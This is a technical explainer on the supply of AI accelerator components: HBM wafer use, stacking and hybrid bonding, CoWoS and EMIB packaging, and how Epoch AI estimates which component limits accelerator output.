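The industry calls the full difference in wafer use the trade ratio. It is the number of wafers needed to make a given number of bits as HBM, divided by the number needed to make them as DDR5 on the same generation of DRAM technology. In March 2024, Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* put the ratio for HBM3E at about three. Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, told analysts on the same call that this ratio was common across the industry, according to Insider Monkey's transcript.

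A rough calculation shows how the factor of three could arise. Lower density accounts for a factor of 1.85, leaving about 1.6. A stacking yield of 89% would explain a further 1.13, and the base die, if Micron counts it, adds 1.08 because there is one for every 12 DRAM dies. The remaining factor of about 1.3 would mean that the share of good DRAM dies on an HBM wafer is about three-quarters of the share on a DDR5 wafer. The split is approximate because the inputs come from different companies and products, but it fits the view that more is lost on the wafer than in stacking.

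Micron expected a higher ratio for HBM4 because of its greater performance and more complex packaging, but it has not given an exact figure in its prepared remarks. In December 2025 it still spoke of a 3-to-1 ratio that would increase with future generations, and S&P Global (2026) reported in June that Micron now put the ratio above three. *MU (2025 - Q3)*, a summary of Micron's June 2025 earnings call on dafinchi.ai, puts the HBM4 ratio above three and moving towards four. Micron has some reason to stress the number, because it benefits when investors and customers believe that memory will stay scarce, but the difference in density alone accounts for more than half of the ratio.

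If HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as DDR5, the 288 GB of HBM in one B300 uses as much as 864 GB of DDR5, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each. At the same ratio, and if LPDDR5X needs about as many wafers per gigabyte as DDR5, the 20.7 TB of HBM4 in a full Vera Rubin rack uses more wafer capacity than the rack's 54 TB of LPDDR5X.

HBM also needs far more wafers than the logic does. SK Hynix's HBM4 stack measures 12.8 by 11 mm, and by the earlier dies-per-wafer formula, about 430 dies that size fit on a 300 mm wafer. The real number is slightly higher because the DRAM dies are a little smaller than the stack. The 6.9 million DRAM dies in 1,000 Rubin racks would take about 16,000 wafers before losses, compared with 2,700 to 4,600 logic wafers with losses included. A DRAM wafer costs much less to make than a 3 nm logic wafer, but it still takes up factory space, and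 those 16,000 wafers are no longer available for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

### Why analysts count TSV capacity

A memory maker with a large DRAM factory has to install machines to etch, fill and expose the TSVs, along with more equipment for the bumps, before it can turn all its wafers into HBM. Patel and colleagues call the TSV tools the main bottleneck in converting DRAM capacity to HBM. Companies and analysts therefore state HBM capacity as TSV capacity, the number of wafers per month that the TSV line can process.

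Suppose a company makes 100,000 DRAM wafers a month and can put TSVs in 30,000 of them. Its HBM capacity is then about 30,000 wafers a month, however strong the demand, and the other 70,000 can only become ordinary DRAM. If the company installs more TSV tools, it can make more HBM, but each additional gigabyte of HBM reduces its output of ordinary DRAM by about three gigabytes.

TSV capacity limits how many HBM stacks a company can make, but it is a poor guide to how many the company can sell. Two companies with equal capacity can have very different yields, and one may lack a customer's approval. In 2025, Patel and colleagues judged Samsung's HBM yields to be worse than those of SK Hynix and Micron. They noted that this, ironically, helped raise memory prices, because Samsung's wasted wafers reduced the total supply of DRAM.

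### The limit on height

Adding dies to a stack is the simplest way to give an accelerator more memory without enlarging the package. But the stack cannot be taller than the logic die beside it, because both have to touch the same cold plate, the metal block that carries away their heat. Logic wafers are 775 µm thick, and Jaesik Lee, a packaging executive at SK Hynix, said at the August conference that this thickness also limits the height of the memory stack, Tom's Hardware reported.

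Up to HBM3E, stacks could be at most 720 µm tall, and stacks of 12 dies joined by bumps had nearly reached that limit. JEDEC raised it to 775 µm for HBM4, but the extra 55 µm is not much for four more dies, so SK Hynix had to thin the dies and halve the gaps between them to build 16-high HBM4. The main problem in manufacturing the 16-high stack is filling such narrow gaps without trapping air while keeping the dies flat. In August 2026, SK Hynix announced mass production of 12-high HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, while customers were still testing its 16-high version (Financial News, 2026).

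Heat also becomes a problem. Thinner dies contain a higher proportion of oxide, which conducts heat poorly, and faster wires put more power into the same area. SK Hynix expects heat to be the main constraint in stacks of 20 or more dies.

Hybrid bonding would save height in the stack by removing the bumps between dies. The manufacturer polishes each die until its surface is almost perfectly flat, with small copper pads set into silicon oxide. It then places one die directly on another at room temperature. Heating them to more than 200°C joins oxide to oxide and copper to copper. Without gaps between the dies, a stack of the same height can hold more dies, or thicker ones that are easier to handle.

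Hybrid bonding also helps with cooling, but less in a full package than in a bare stack. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes Samsung's measurements of both. For the stack alone, hybrid bonding reduced thermal resistance by about 19% compared with thermocompression. In a package with two GPU dies and eight stacks, it reduced the HBM's total thermal resistance by only 7.7% with liquid cooling and 3.5% with air, because much of the resistance lies outside the stack. Samsung estimated that the package could use about 4% more power at the same temperature.

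The main objections to hybrid bonding are cost and yield. Patel and colleagues point out that manufacturers already find it difficult and expensive to bond just two dies this way, and an HBM stack would need 16 or more such bonds. Polishing can leave the copper pads slightly lower than the oxide around them, a defect called dishing. If the pads are too low, they do not meet. Other products use hybrid bonding mainly because it allows far more connections per square millimetre, which HBM does not need. The equipment is also expensive and takes up more factory space. In March 2026, SK Hynix reportedly ordered its first hybrid bonding system for mass production, a single line costing around 20 billion won ($15 million).

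Memory makers have repeatedly postponed the switch to hybrid bonding. Samsung said in May 2025 that it would use hybrid bonding for HBM4. In April 2026, TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Completes 12-High Hybrid Bonding HBM Validation* (2026) reported that the industry still expected adoption to begin with 16-high HBM4 in late 2026 or 2027. SK Hynix had by then validated a 12-high hybrid-bonded stack but did not disclose the yield. By July, the near-term case for hybrid bonding had weakened at both companies, according to Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM* (2026). TechNews' *三星混合鍵合 HBM 延至 2029 年，瞄準輝達 Feynman 平台一次亮相* (2026) reported that Samsung might delay volume production until 2029 or 2030.

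In August, Lee said that SK Hynix did not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, which makes HBM5 the earliest possibility. Problems with process control and cost could delay hybrid bonding further, according to *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026).

This is partly because the older methods keep improving. SK Hynix plans to use MR-MUF for 16-high HBM4 and HBM4E, and as an intermediate step it is evaluating a version without flux, the chemical that cleans solder before it melts. Companies are also discussing a height limit of 825 to 900 µm for 20-high stacks. This would again reduce the need for hybrid bonding, but the logic die would have to match the new height, and current equipment does not accept thicker logic wafers. For the next few years, accelerator designers can probably expect stacks of 12 and 16 dies, and a large increase in capacity per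 stack would have to come from denser DRAM.

### The base die becomes a logic chip

In earlier generations of HBM, memory makers produced the base die with their own DRAM technology. DRAM processes are good at making cells that hold a charge, but their transistors are slow, and an HBM4 base die has to drive twice as many wires as before without using too much power. SK Hynix therefore now buys its base die from TSMC, which makes it on a logic process.

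SK Hynix now depends on a foundry for the base die, which it needs to finish a stack. Samsung has its own foundry business. Micron develops and manufactures its HBM4 base die itself, according to its *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). This protects Micron from shortages at TSMC, but it has to reach the speeds Nvidia requires with its own transistors.

Eight base dies of 12.8 by 11 mm total about 1,130 mm² of silicon, compared with 1,600 mm² for Rubin's two logic dies. If all the stacks in 1,000 racks had foundry-made base dies of this size, the base dies would take about 1,300 wafers before losses. Base dies do not yet compete directly with Rubin's logic dies for production lines, because SK Hynix's base die uses an older process.

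This may change with custom HBM, in which the base die takes over some of the accelerator's work. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that circuits for communicating with HBM occupy about 16% of the area of Rubin's logic dies. The chip designer Marvell says that its custom base die, made on an advanced logic process, can reduce the area these circuits take up on the accelerator by around 60%. On Rubin, that would free roughly 150 mm² for computing, but more than 1,000 mm² of base dies per accelerator would have to be made on a more advanced process. Nvidia has announced that Feynman, the generation planned to follow Rubin, will use custom HBM.

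A custom base die also ties the finished stack to one customer. The JEDEC standard lets an accelerator designer buy from any of the three memory makers and a memory maker sell surplus stacks to other customers. A stack built around Nvidia's own interface would fit only Nvidia's accelerators.

In July 2026, JEDEC also published a standard called SPHBM4, which cuts the number of data wires to 512. It uses the same DRAM dies on a different base die, and each wire has to run about four times as fast. With fewer wires, the stack can sit on an ordinary substrate without a silicon interposer. This could relieve a shortage of packaging, but it does not reduce the number of DRAM wafers needed.

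### Customer approval

Memory makers need approval, called qualification, for each new accelerator. The accelerator's designer tests samples for speed, power use, heat and reliability, both alone and in the complete package. Designers have good reason to be strict, because a single bad stack in a finished package cannot be replaced, unlike a memory module in a server. Patel and colleagues also write that HBM is the most common cause of GPU failures in large data centres.

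Samsung's HBM3E is the best-known example of a failed attempt. Samsung announced a 12-high stack in February 2024. That May, Reuters reported that Samsung's HBM had not passed Nvidia's tests because of problems with heat and power consumption, which Samsung disputed. South Korean media first reported Nvidia's approval of the 12-high version in September 2025, about 19 months after the announcement. In the meantime, Samsung had the factories, the TSV lines and a working product, but this capacity was of little use to Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM.

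Even a smooth qualification can take months. Micron had delivered HBM4 samples to several customers by June 2025 and began shipping HBM4 for Vera Rubin in March 2026, at least nine months later. Memory makers try to save time by increasing production during testing. If the customer then asks for a change to the DRAM or base die, the makers have to start again with new wafers, and the stacks already made may be worth little.

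New factories go through the same process. When Micron described its first Idaho factory in June 2025, it expected the first DRAM wafers in the second half of 2027, "with customer qualifications to follow". It now expects them in mid-2027, but testing only starts then, so saleable memory will come later.

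## How memory and logic are joined in one package

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires, so the eight stacks in a Rubin accelerator need 16,384, plus wires for commands, timing and power. A circuit board cannot fit that many around one processor. Advanced packaging fits them by placing the memory and logic on a layer of much finer wiring.

### Why the memory has to sit beside the logic

A stack that faces the logic with an 11 mm edge has 186 data wires per millimetre of that edge. Copper lines on a circuit board are typically about 75 µm wide with gaps just as wide, which allows six or seven per millimetre in each layer. An organic package substrate, made of resin and glass fibre, fits around 50 if its lines and gaps are 10 µm wide. One stack's data wires would then fill four layers, and the grounded lines that keep neighbouring signals from interfering would need still more space. Silicon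 wiring is far denser. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 TSMC paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues, describes lines 0.8 µm wide with 0.8 µm gaps, or 625 per millimetre in one layer.

The contacts under the dies also have to be dense. On an interposer, solder bumps sit 30 to 60 µm apart. At 45 µm, a square millimetre holds about 490 of them. The larger bumps that connect to a substrate are usually at least 130 µm apart, which allows fewer than 60 per square millimetre.

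Even silicon interposers are running out of room for wiring. Ahmad and colleagues report Samsung's estimate that HBM4E, the faster version of HBM4, could need twice as many interposer layers as HBM3E and five times as many as HBM2. Samsung's design has eight layers, six of them for signals.

A longer wire between memory and logic stores more charge, so the circuit driving it uses more energy each time the signal changes. Rubin's 19.2 TB/s is about 154 trillion bits per second, so every extra picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit adds about 154 watts. Long wires also blur fast signals, so the receiver needs extra circuits to recover them. In Marvell's example of a standard HBM connection, the wires on the interposer are 6.5 mm long. Marvell's custom base die would shorten them to 1.5 mm.

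The memory therefore has to be right next to the logic, and the length of the logic die's edge limits how many stacks fit there. The largest die a lithography machine can print is about 25.5 by 32.5 mm. Joining two of these dies along their long edges leaves four short edges, each with room for two stacks 11 mm wide, for a total of eight, as on the B300 and Rubin. The two remaining long edges have to carry the connections to other accelerators and the rest of the server.

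A larger die would not solve this, even if it were possible to print one. Doubling its length and width would quadruple the area for arithmetic but only double the edge. Wires from a second row of stacks would have to run past the first row and still enter the logic die through the same edge. Ahmad and colleagues describe a possible way around this, in which a custom base die passes data on to more memory behind it. This would add capacity, but the extra memory would share the first stack's connection to the logic die.

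### Ordinary, 2.5D and 3D packages

In an ordinary package, the die sits directly on the substrate. If there are several dies, the substrate's coarse wiring connects them.

In a 2.5D package, the dies lie side by side on an interposer, which carries signals between them. The arrangement is called 2.5D rather than 3D because the interposer has no working circuits of its own, according to *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, another TSMC paper, by Hou, Lee and colleagues.

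In 3D stacking, one working die sits on top of another. An HBM stack is built this way, so an accelerator that places one beside a logic die on an interposer is a 2.5D package with 3D parts. TSMC also stacks logic on logic with a bonding method that needs no bumps. TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect* lists this method alongside CoWoS as one of the company's main ways of connecting chips.

Placing HBM directly on the logic die would give the shortest wires and remove the limit set by the die's edge, but most of the logic's heat, which can exceed a kilowatt, would then have to pass through the DRAM to reach the cold plate. DRAM cells lose their charge faster when hot, so the memory would have to refresh more often and might stop working reliably.

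### CoWoS step by step

TSMC has produced CoWoS packages in volume since 2012. In the original version, CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon.

To make the interposer, TSMC forms TSVs in a 300 mm silicon wafer and builds several layers of wiring on top. It can also build in capacitors, which store a little charge close to the logic and steady the voltage when the logic suddenly draws more current.

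Machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer and attach them by melting small solder bumps. This step is the "chip-on-wafer" in chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS).

A liquid resin called underfill flows into the gaps around the bumps and hardens. Moulding compound then fills the space between the dies, and grinding exposes their backs so that heat can escape.

TSMC thins the interposer wafer by grinding its back to expose the TSVs, as memory makers do with DRAM wafers, and adds the larger bumps that will connect it to the substrate.

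**Cutting.** A saw separates the wafer into modules, each with its own interposer, logic and memory.

TSMC solders each module to a package substrate, fills the gap with more underfill, and attaches a metal lid or a stiffening ring. The finished package then goes through electrical tests.

TSMC finishes the interposer's wiring before attaching any dies, so a flaw in that wiring doesn't have to waste a logic die or a memory stack. Once the dies are attached, errors in the remaining steps can ruin all of them.

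### The reticle limit and three kinds of interposer

A lithography machine can print only a limited area in one exposure, which Hu and colleagues put at about 830 mm². This reticle limit also applies to interposers, but an interposer for two 800 mm² logic dies and eight memory stacks has to be more than three times that size.

TSMC's first solution was stitching. The machine prints neighbouring areas with different masks, or reticles, and the wires meet at the boundaries. With four masks, TSMC reached about 2,500 mm², three times the area one reticle can print. TSMC's product page *CoWoS* now gives the limit for CoWoS-S as 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 mm². Hu and colleagues write that going further would slow production considerably and make the wires harder to align at the boundaries.

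Yield also falls as interposers get larger. Suppose 99.5% of 100 mm² areas on an interposer wafer have no flaw. A 2,500 mm² interposer covers 25 such areas and has an 88% chance of being flawless. For a 5,000 mm² interposer, the chance is 78%.

**CoWoS-R** replaces the silicon with thin layers of copper and polymer, called redistribution layers. Its lines and the gaps between them are at least 2 µm wide, giving it less than half the wiring density of the silicon described by Hu and colleagues. The polymer is slightly flexible and absorbs some of the stress between the dies and the substrate. Volume production began in 2023. Marvell's custom HBM design uses an organic interposer of this kind to reduce packaging costs. The coarser lines are sufficient partly because the design's memory connection needs half as many data channels as standard HBM4.

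**CoWoS-L** uses silicon in the interposer only where two dies must exchange a lot of data. TSMC builds copper posts on a temporary carrier wafer, places small silicon chips with dense wiring between them, and fills the gaps with moulding compound. It then polishes the surface flat and adds a redistribution layer. The result works as one large interposer, with the small chips acting as bridges between neighbouring dies. Hu and colleagues embedded more than ten of these chips in a 43 by 58 mm test interposer.

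The bridges solve two problems of large silicon interposers. Each bridge fits within a single exposure, so TSMC no longer has to stitch exposures together. TSMC also tests the bridges before embedding them, so a flaw in the silicon means discarding one small chip instead of 2,500 mm² of wiring.

In 2024, TSMC began producing the first CoWoS-L product, 3.5 reticles in size, and developing a 5.5-reticle version, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. By August 2026, CoWoS-L could handle 5.5 reticles, and TSMC was promising more than 14 by the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*. Tom's Hardware also reports that Google moved to CoWoS-L with its seventh-generation TPU, but Epoch AI still models TPUs as using CoWoS-S.

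Large packages have mechanical problems that bridges do not solve. In 2023, Hou and colleagues expected an interposer of five to six reticles to be 75 to 85 mm long and considered mounting it on the substrate the main technical bottleneck. The module bends as it heats, so some bumps may fail to touch while others press together. They proposed extending the redistribution layers across the entire substrate, which would allow contacts 400 to 500 µm apart. Their samples, 91 mm on a side, passed early stress tests, but some tests covered only one or two packages.

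### What went wrong with Blackwell

Nvidia adopted CoWoS-L for Blackwell in 2024, and the first packages had a low yield. That August, it told investors that it had changed a mask for the Blackwell GPU to improve production yield. In October, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the chips worked but a design flaw had kept the yield low, and that the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault.

Nvidia did not specify the physical cause in its statements. Tom's Hardware describes an alleged mismatch in how much the GPU dies, bridges, interposer and substrate expand when heated, which made packages warp and fail. This is plausible because silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per °C and an organic substrate by around 15. When a package cools by 200°C after soldering, a 54 mm width of silicon shrinks by 28 µm and the same width of free substrate by 162 µm. At each edge the two materials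 would end up 67 µm out of line, more than the distance between two neighbouring microbumps. Because the solder and resin hold them together, the package bends instead. The mismatch grows in proportion to the package's width.

Nvidia presumably used the new mask to change the wiring and bumps on the die so that they tolerate more stress, since a mask cannot change how much a material expands. Epoch AI writes that the mask change had resolved the yield problem by late 2024.

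TSMC's own tests had not revealed this problem. Hu and colleagues built a package with eight HBM stacks and an interposer of about 2,500 mm², and it survived 1,500 temperature cycles between −40 and 125°C. But a test chamber heats a package evenly, while a working GPU is much hotter in some places than in others. Each new combination of dies, bridges and substrate can also behave differently, and Tom's Hardware suggests that larger packages may lose yield in the same way.

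### How many packages fit on a wafer

The number of interposers per wafer depends on how many rectangles fit inside a circle. Suppose the interposers are squares of side *s*, laid out in a grid so that a saw can cut straight across. With 3 mm lost at the edge, the usable radius is 147 mm. A block of *m* by *n* squares, centred on the wafer, fits if

(ms/2)² + (ns/2)² ≤ 147²

Enlarging a square interposer from 50 mm to 54 mm per side increases its area by 17% but reduces the number that fit on a wafer by 24%, from 21 to 16. The 50 mm squares fit in a five-by-five block without its four corner squares, which would extend past the edge limit. The farthest points of this arrangement are 146 mm from the wafer's centre, just inside the limit. With 54 mm squares, they would be 157 mm from the centre, so the best alternative is rows of three, five, five and three.

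| Side | Area | Reticles | Interposers per wafer | Share of the wafer used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | 1,600 mm² | 1.9 | 32 | 72% |
| 50 mm | 2,500 mm² | 3.0 | 21 | 74% |
| 54 mm | 2,916 mm² | 3.5 | 16 | 66% |
| 67.5 mm | 4,556 mm² | 5.5 | 9 | 58% |
| 108 mm | 11,664 mm² | 14 | 2 | 33% |

Real interposers are not exactly square, and their shape can slightly change how many fit. Hu and colleagues' 43 by 58 mm interposer has almost the same area as the 50 mm square, but only 20 fit.

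The approximation used earlier for logic dies undercounts pieces this large, giving 11 per wafer at 54 mm instead of 16. If the B300 and Rubin interposers are about this size, a wafer holds 16 of them rather than the 13 estimated earlier. The 1,000 Rubin racks would then need 4,500 packaging wafers before losses, down from 5,500.

A packaging line that processes 10,000 wafers a month can start 160,000 packages of 3.5 reticles, or 90,000 of 5.5. Each larger package holds more logic and memory, which makes up for much of that drop. The rest is lost because larger packages leave more wasted space around the wafer's rim. Going from 3.5 to 5.5 reticles reduces the total interposer area per wafer by 12%, and going from 3.5 to 14 reduces it by half. Forecasts that count only wafers per month therefore overstate how much computing power new packaging capacity will add if packages keep growing.

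Larger packages also cost more to assemble. Epoch AI uses a price of $12,000 for a CoWoS-S wafer, or about $570 per package at 21 packages per wafer. For CoWoS-L, it uses $17,000 per wafer, or about $1,060 per package at 16 packages per wafer.

### What a failed package costs

A package fails if any of its important connections fails. The B300 has ten large parts on its interposer. If each attachment succeeds 99.8% of the time and nothing else goes wrong, 98% of packages work. With 20 parts, 96% work. The dies can also have flaws that earlier tests missed.

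If one part is bad, the manufacturer has to scrap the whole package, because the hardened underfill and moulding compound make it impractical to remove that part. In 2025, the four large accelerator designers spent about $3.80 on memory and $0.84 on logic for every dollar they spent on CoWoS. At those proportions, scrapping a package that cost $1,060 to assemble also wastes nearly $5,000 of memory and logic. The loss is probably higher now, since memory prices have risen.

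Epoch AI therefore counts these losses when it estimates demand for all three components:

packaging wafers = accelerators / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

and it likewise divides the logic and memory in the finished accelerators by the packaging yield. For the 72,000 accelerators in 1,000 Rubin racks, a yield of 98% means about 1,500 failed packages, which contain some 11,800 HBM stacks and 2,900 logic dies. At 90%, there would be 8,000 failures, with 64,000 stacks and 16,000 logic dies.

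Epoch AI estimated yields of 95–99% for CoWoS-S and less for CoWoS-L through the end of 2025, and yields have probably improved since. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported in May that TSMC's CoWoS yields were above 98%. If this holds for CoWoS-L too, raising the yield to 100% would add only about 2% to output, so any large increase has to come from new packaging lines or a different process.

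### EMIB and EMIB-T

Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) connects dies through small silicon bridges embedded in the package substrate, instead of through an interposer. The edges of the dies sit above a bridge, where the bumps are closer together than elsewhere. In one of Intel's test packages, the bump spacing ranges from 36 to 110 µm. Power and all signals that don't cross a bridge travel through the substrate.

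Using bridges saves wafers. Intel has tested a bridge of 3 by 18 mm, and roughly 1,170 of that size would fit on a 300 mm wafer. At 20 bridges per package, one wafer could supply about 58 packages.

EMIB and CoWoS-L both avoid the reticle limit because their bridges are small. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Ahmad and colleagues' article, considers this EMIB's main advantage, but Tom's Hardware correctly points out that CoWoS-L shares it. EMIB still has an advantage because its substrates come from rectangular panels, while TSMC assembles its interposers on round wafers, where large ones waste a lot of space. This advantage grows with package size.

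Ordinary EMIB has trouble delivering power because the bridge blocks the direct path from the substrate to the die above, so current has to flow in from the side. EMIB-T adds TSVs to the bridge so power can go straight through. Intel says this reduces the voltage drop by 68–80%. The newer bridges also contain capacitors and a mesh of power wiring, which matter for HBM4E because it needs more power connections in the same space as its signals.

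Intel has shipped more than 150 million units that use the older, simpler EMIB or Foveros, its 3D stacking method, according to Kwon (2026) in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*. Its Clearwater Forest server processor connects 17 dies with 12 bridges. In mid-2026, however, Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028* noted that no named outside AI customer was yet using EMIB or Foveros in volume production.

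At a briefing on 4 December 2026, Intel said it had started initial production for the first EMIB-T customer and would increase volumes in 2027, Kwon reports. The packages measure 120 by 120 mm and correspond to nine reticles. Intel has also validated HBM from three memory makers, presumably SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, for packages of this size.

Google reportedly plans to use EMIB-T for its ninth-generation TPU. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Microsoft is the first company to commit to EMIB publicly. Intel (2026) announced the agreement on 18 November, and Microsoft plans to use EMIB in its own AI chips. The announcement gave no contract value or volume (Eastmoney, *微软扩大与英特尔合作 自研AI芯片首度引入EMIB封装*, 2026), so it is hard to tell how much CoWoS capacity the agreement might replace.

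Customers may be choosing EMIB-T as much for its availability as for its design. Asked about Intel's technology in July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that CoWoS capacity remained "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Tom's Hardware suggests that Google may have been unable to get enough CoWoS-L.

EMIB-T still has several disadvantages. Signals between dies that do not share a bridge must use the substrate's coarse wiring or cross several bridges, while CoWoS-L offers finer wiring across the whole package. Ahmad and colleagues also consider TSMC ahead in capacitors and in building active circuits into the bridges. Spacing the bumps less than 25 µm apart would leave very little solder in each one and make short circuits and open connections much more likely.

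Yield may be the biggest uncertainty. Hess (2026), in *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction*, reported in August that EMIB-T yield had reached 90%, which would mean five times as many failures as a 98% yield. But the cost depends on which step the figure covers. Intel loses only the substrate if it finds a bad bridge or substrate before attaching the dies, whereas later failures also destroy customers' logic and memory. Intel said in December that its substrate yield was above its year-end target, but Kwon's account does not include the number.

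### Panels instead of wafers

Panel-level packaging replaces the round wafer with a large rectangular sheet. A sheet of 510 by 515 mm, a common size for substrates, has 3.7 times the area of a wafer. It holds 49 interposers of 67.5 mm, which fill 85% of its area, compared with nine filling 58% of a wafer. For the 108 mm interposer, the count rises from two to 16.

Such a large sheet is hard to work with at the precision HBM needs. Panels bend as layers of different materials heat and cool, and machines have to align each new layer with the one below across half a metre. Much of the equipment for fine wiring was designed for round wafers, so manufacturers need new tools to print, polish and handle panels.

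Samsung put a panel-packaged processor in a smartwatch in 2018, but that package was tiny and had no HBM. EMIB also benefits from panels, although its finest wiring is on bridges made on wafers. TSMC has been developing a panel version of CoWoS called CoPoS, and press reports in 2025 pointed to a pilot line in 2026 and volume production around 2028 or 2029. The B300 and Rubin use CoWoS on wafers.

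Very large packages can also be hard to handle after assembly. In 2026, Intel showed a test package of 240 by 240 mm, about a quarter of a panel. Ahmad and colleagues saw it at Intel's booth and described its warping as severe. Intel's long-term roadmap still includes a package of this size, with more than 200 bridges.

### Glass substrates

A glass substrate replaces the resin and glass fibre in the middle of an ordinary substrate with a sheet of solid glass. This reduces warping because glass is stiff and manufacturers can adjust its composition so that it expands by only a few parts per million per degree. With a glass that expands by 5 parts per million per degree, the mismatch at the edge of the 54 mm package would fall from 67 µm to 13 µm. Glass is also flatter, which allows finer lines, so some wiring could move from the interposer to the substrate.

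Glass is compatible with the other approaches. A CoWoS module could sit on a glass substrate, manufacturers could embed bridges in the glass, and glass sheets can be as large as panels. Glass could make larger packages practical, but it would not reduce the amount of HBM or logic in an accelerator.

Intel presented glass substrates in 2023 and planned to introduce them in the second half of the decade. Absolics, a subsidiary of the South Korean company SKC, built a factory for them in the US state of Georgia, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics set up a pilot line. The leading accelerators in volume production still use organic substrates.

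The main obstacle is that glass is brittle. Cutting a sheet leaves tiny cracks at the edges, which can spread when the package heats up or when the layers of copper and resin on the glass pull at it. Manufacturers also have to make thousands of holes through the glass and fill them with copper, which expands more than glass when heated. A crack that appears after assembly would destroy the logic and memory too, so accelerator designers have good reason to wait for long reliability tests before putting their most expensive products on glass.

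## What makes a component the bottleneck, and how to calculate it

For a given accelerator design, the supply of each component limits how many accelerators companies can build. The component with the lowest limit is the bottleneck, or binding constraint, and its limit sets the total.

### The lowest ceiling

As a formula,

output = min(S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, S₃/a₃, …)

where S is the supply of a component over some period and a is the amount that manufacturers go through for each working accelerator. Losses count towards a. If an accelerator carries eight memory stacks and 10% of packages fail, manufacturers go through 8/0.9, or about 8.9, stacks for each accelerator they can sell.

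Suppose a manufacturer can get 8,900 memory stacks, 1,500 interposers and 6,000 logic dies in a month. Each accelerator uses eight stacks, one interposer and two logic dies, and 90% of assembled accelerators work. The stacks are enough for about 1,000 working accelerators, the interposers for 1,350 and the logic dies for 2,700, so the stacks limit output to about 1,000. Another 890 stacks would raise output to about 1,100, but extra interposers would not raise it.

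The bottleneck can move even if no supplier changes its output. If the next model carried only five stacks, there would be enough memory for 1,600 accelerators, and packaging would become the limit at 1,350. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* gives this as a reason for tracking components, since accelerators can differ greatly in how much memory, packaging and logic they need.

### Prices, costs and full order books

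A component's price does not show whether it is the bottleneck. HBM would be expensive even if it were plentiful, because it takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM. A bottleneck can also be cheap. Epoch AI puts the price of a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000. With 16 packages and a 90% yield, a wafer produces about 14 working B300s, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earns $38,000 to $49,000 for each. One more wafer therefore allows over half a million dollars of extra sales if packaging is the bottleneck, but none if memory is.

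A component's large share of cost is also a poor guide to whether it is the bottleneck. According to Epoch AI, packaging fell from 19% of component spending in early 2024 to 15% in late 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63%. Yet packaging was in shorter supply than memory around the end of 2024. A missing substrate can stop production even if it accounts for only a few per cent of the cost.

A sold-out supplier may not be the bottleneck either. Its customers have reserved everything it can make, but they may have reserved more than they can use. They have good reason to do so during a shortage, because they can't use the other parts if one is missing. "Sold out" can also describe a group of products when only some are scarce. Epoch AI cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while supply of CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, remained tight.

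Logic is the main example of a soft constraint. TSMC's advanced lines were busy in 2024 and 2025, but most of their output went into phones, PCs and other products. Epoch AI argues that accelerator designers could have increased their share by outbidding those customers, without waiting for new factories. HBM and CoWoS were hard constraints because nearly all of the supply already went into accelerators. Nvidia could outbid AMD for HBM, but total accelerator production could not rise much until someone built more capacity.

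For a soft constraint, S in the formula is the part of the supply that accelerator designers can win from other buyers. If they use 10% of the world's advanced logic, they could in principle get ten times as much. The possible increase shrinks quickly as their share grows. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank IFP, cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would take about 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. At 60%, outbidding everyone else would yield at most 67% more wafers, and at 86% only 16% more. Logic can therefore turn from a soft constraint into a hard one even if supply doesn't fall.

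The distinction also depends on how long buyers can wait. HBM supply is nearly fixed within one quarter. Over a year or two, memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM, so accelerator designers can outbid buyers of laptops and servers for memory too.

### How Epoch AI estimates component use

No company publishes the inputs to the formula. Epoch AI reconstructs them for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon by estimating how many accelerators each company made, converting those counts into component quantities, and dividing by its estimate of world supply.

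Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia accelerators from the company's revenue. Nvidia reported $111.0 billion from AI computing products in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI splits such totals among chip models using Nvidia's remarks to investors, then divides each part by an estimated price. This method gave an estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell accelerators by October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive announced. For the older Hopper generation, it gave 4.3 million, compared with Nvidia's figure of 4 million.

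Google's numbers require more guesswork. Epoch AI takes the AI revenue of Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, subtracts revenue from networking products and other customers, and divides the rest by a TPU price based on manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. That margin could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 65%. A TPU that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin and about $2,860 at 65%, so the same revenue could mean 43% more TPUs at the lower margin. For Amazon, Epoch AI first estimated a total of 2.5 million Trainium2 accelerators, then adopted Amazon's own figure of 1.4 million when the company disclosed it.

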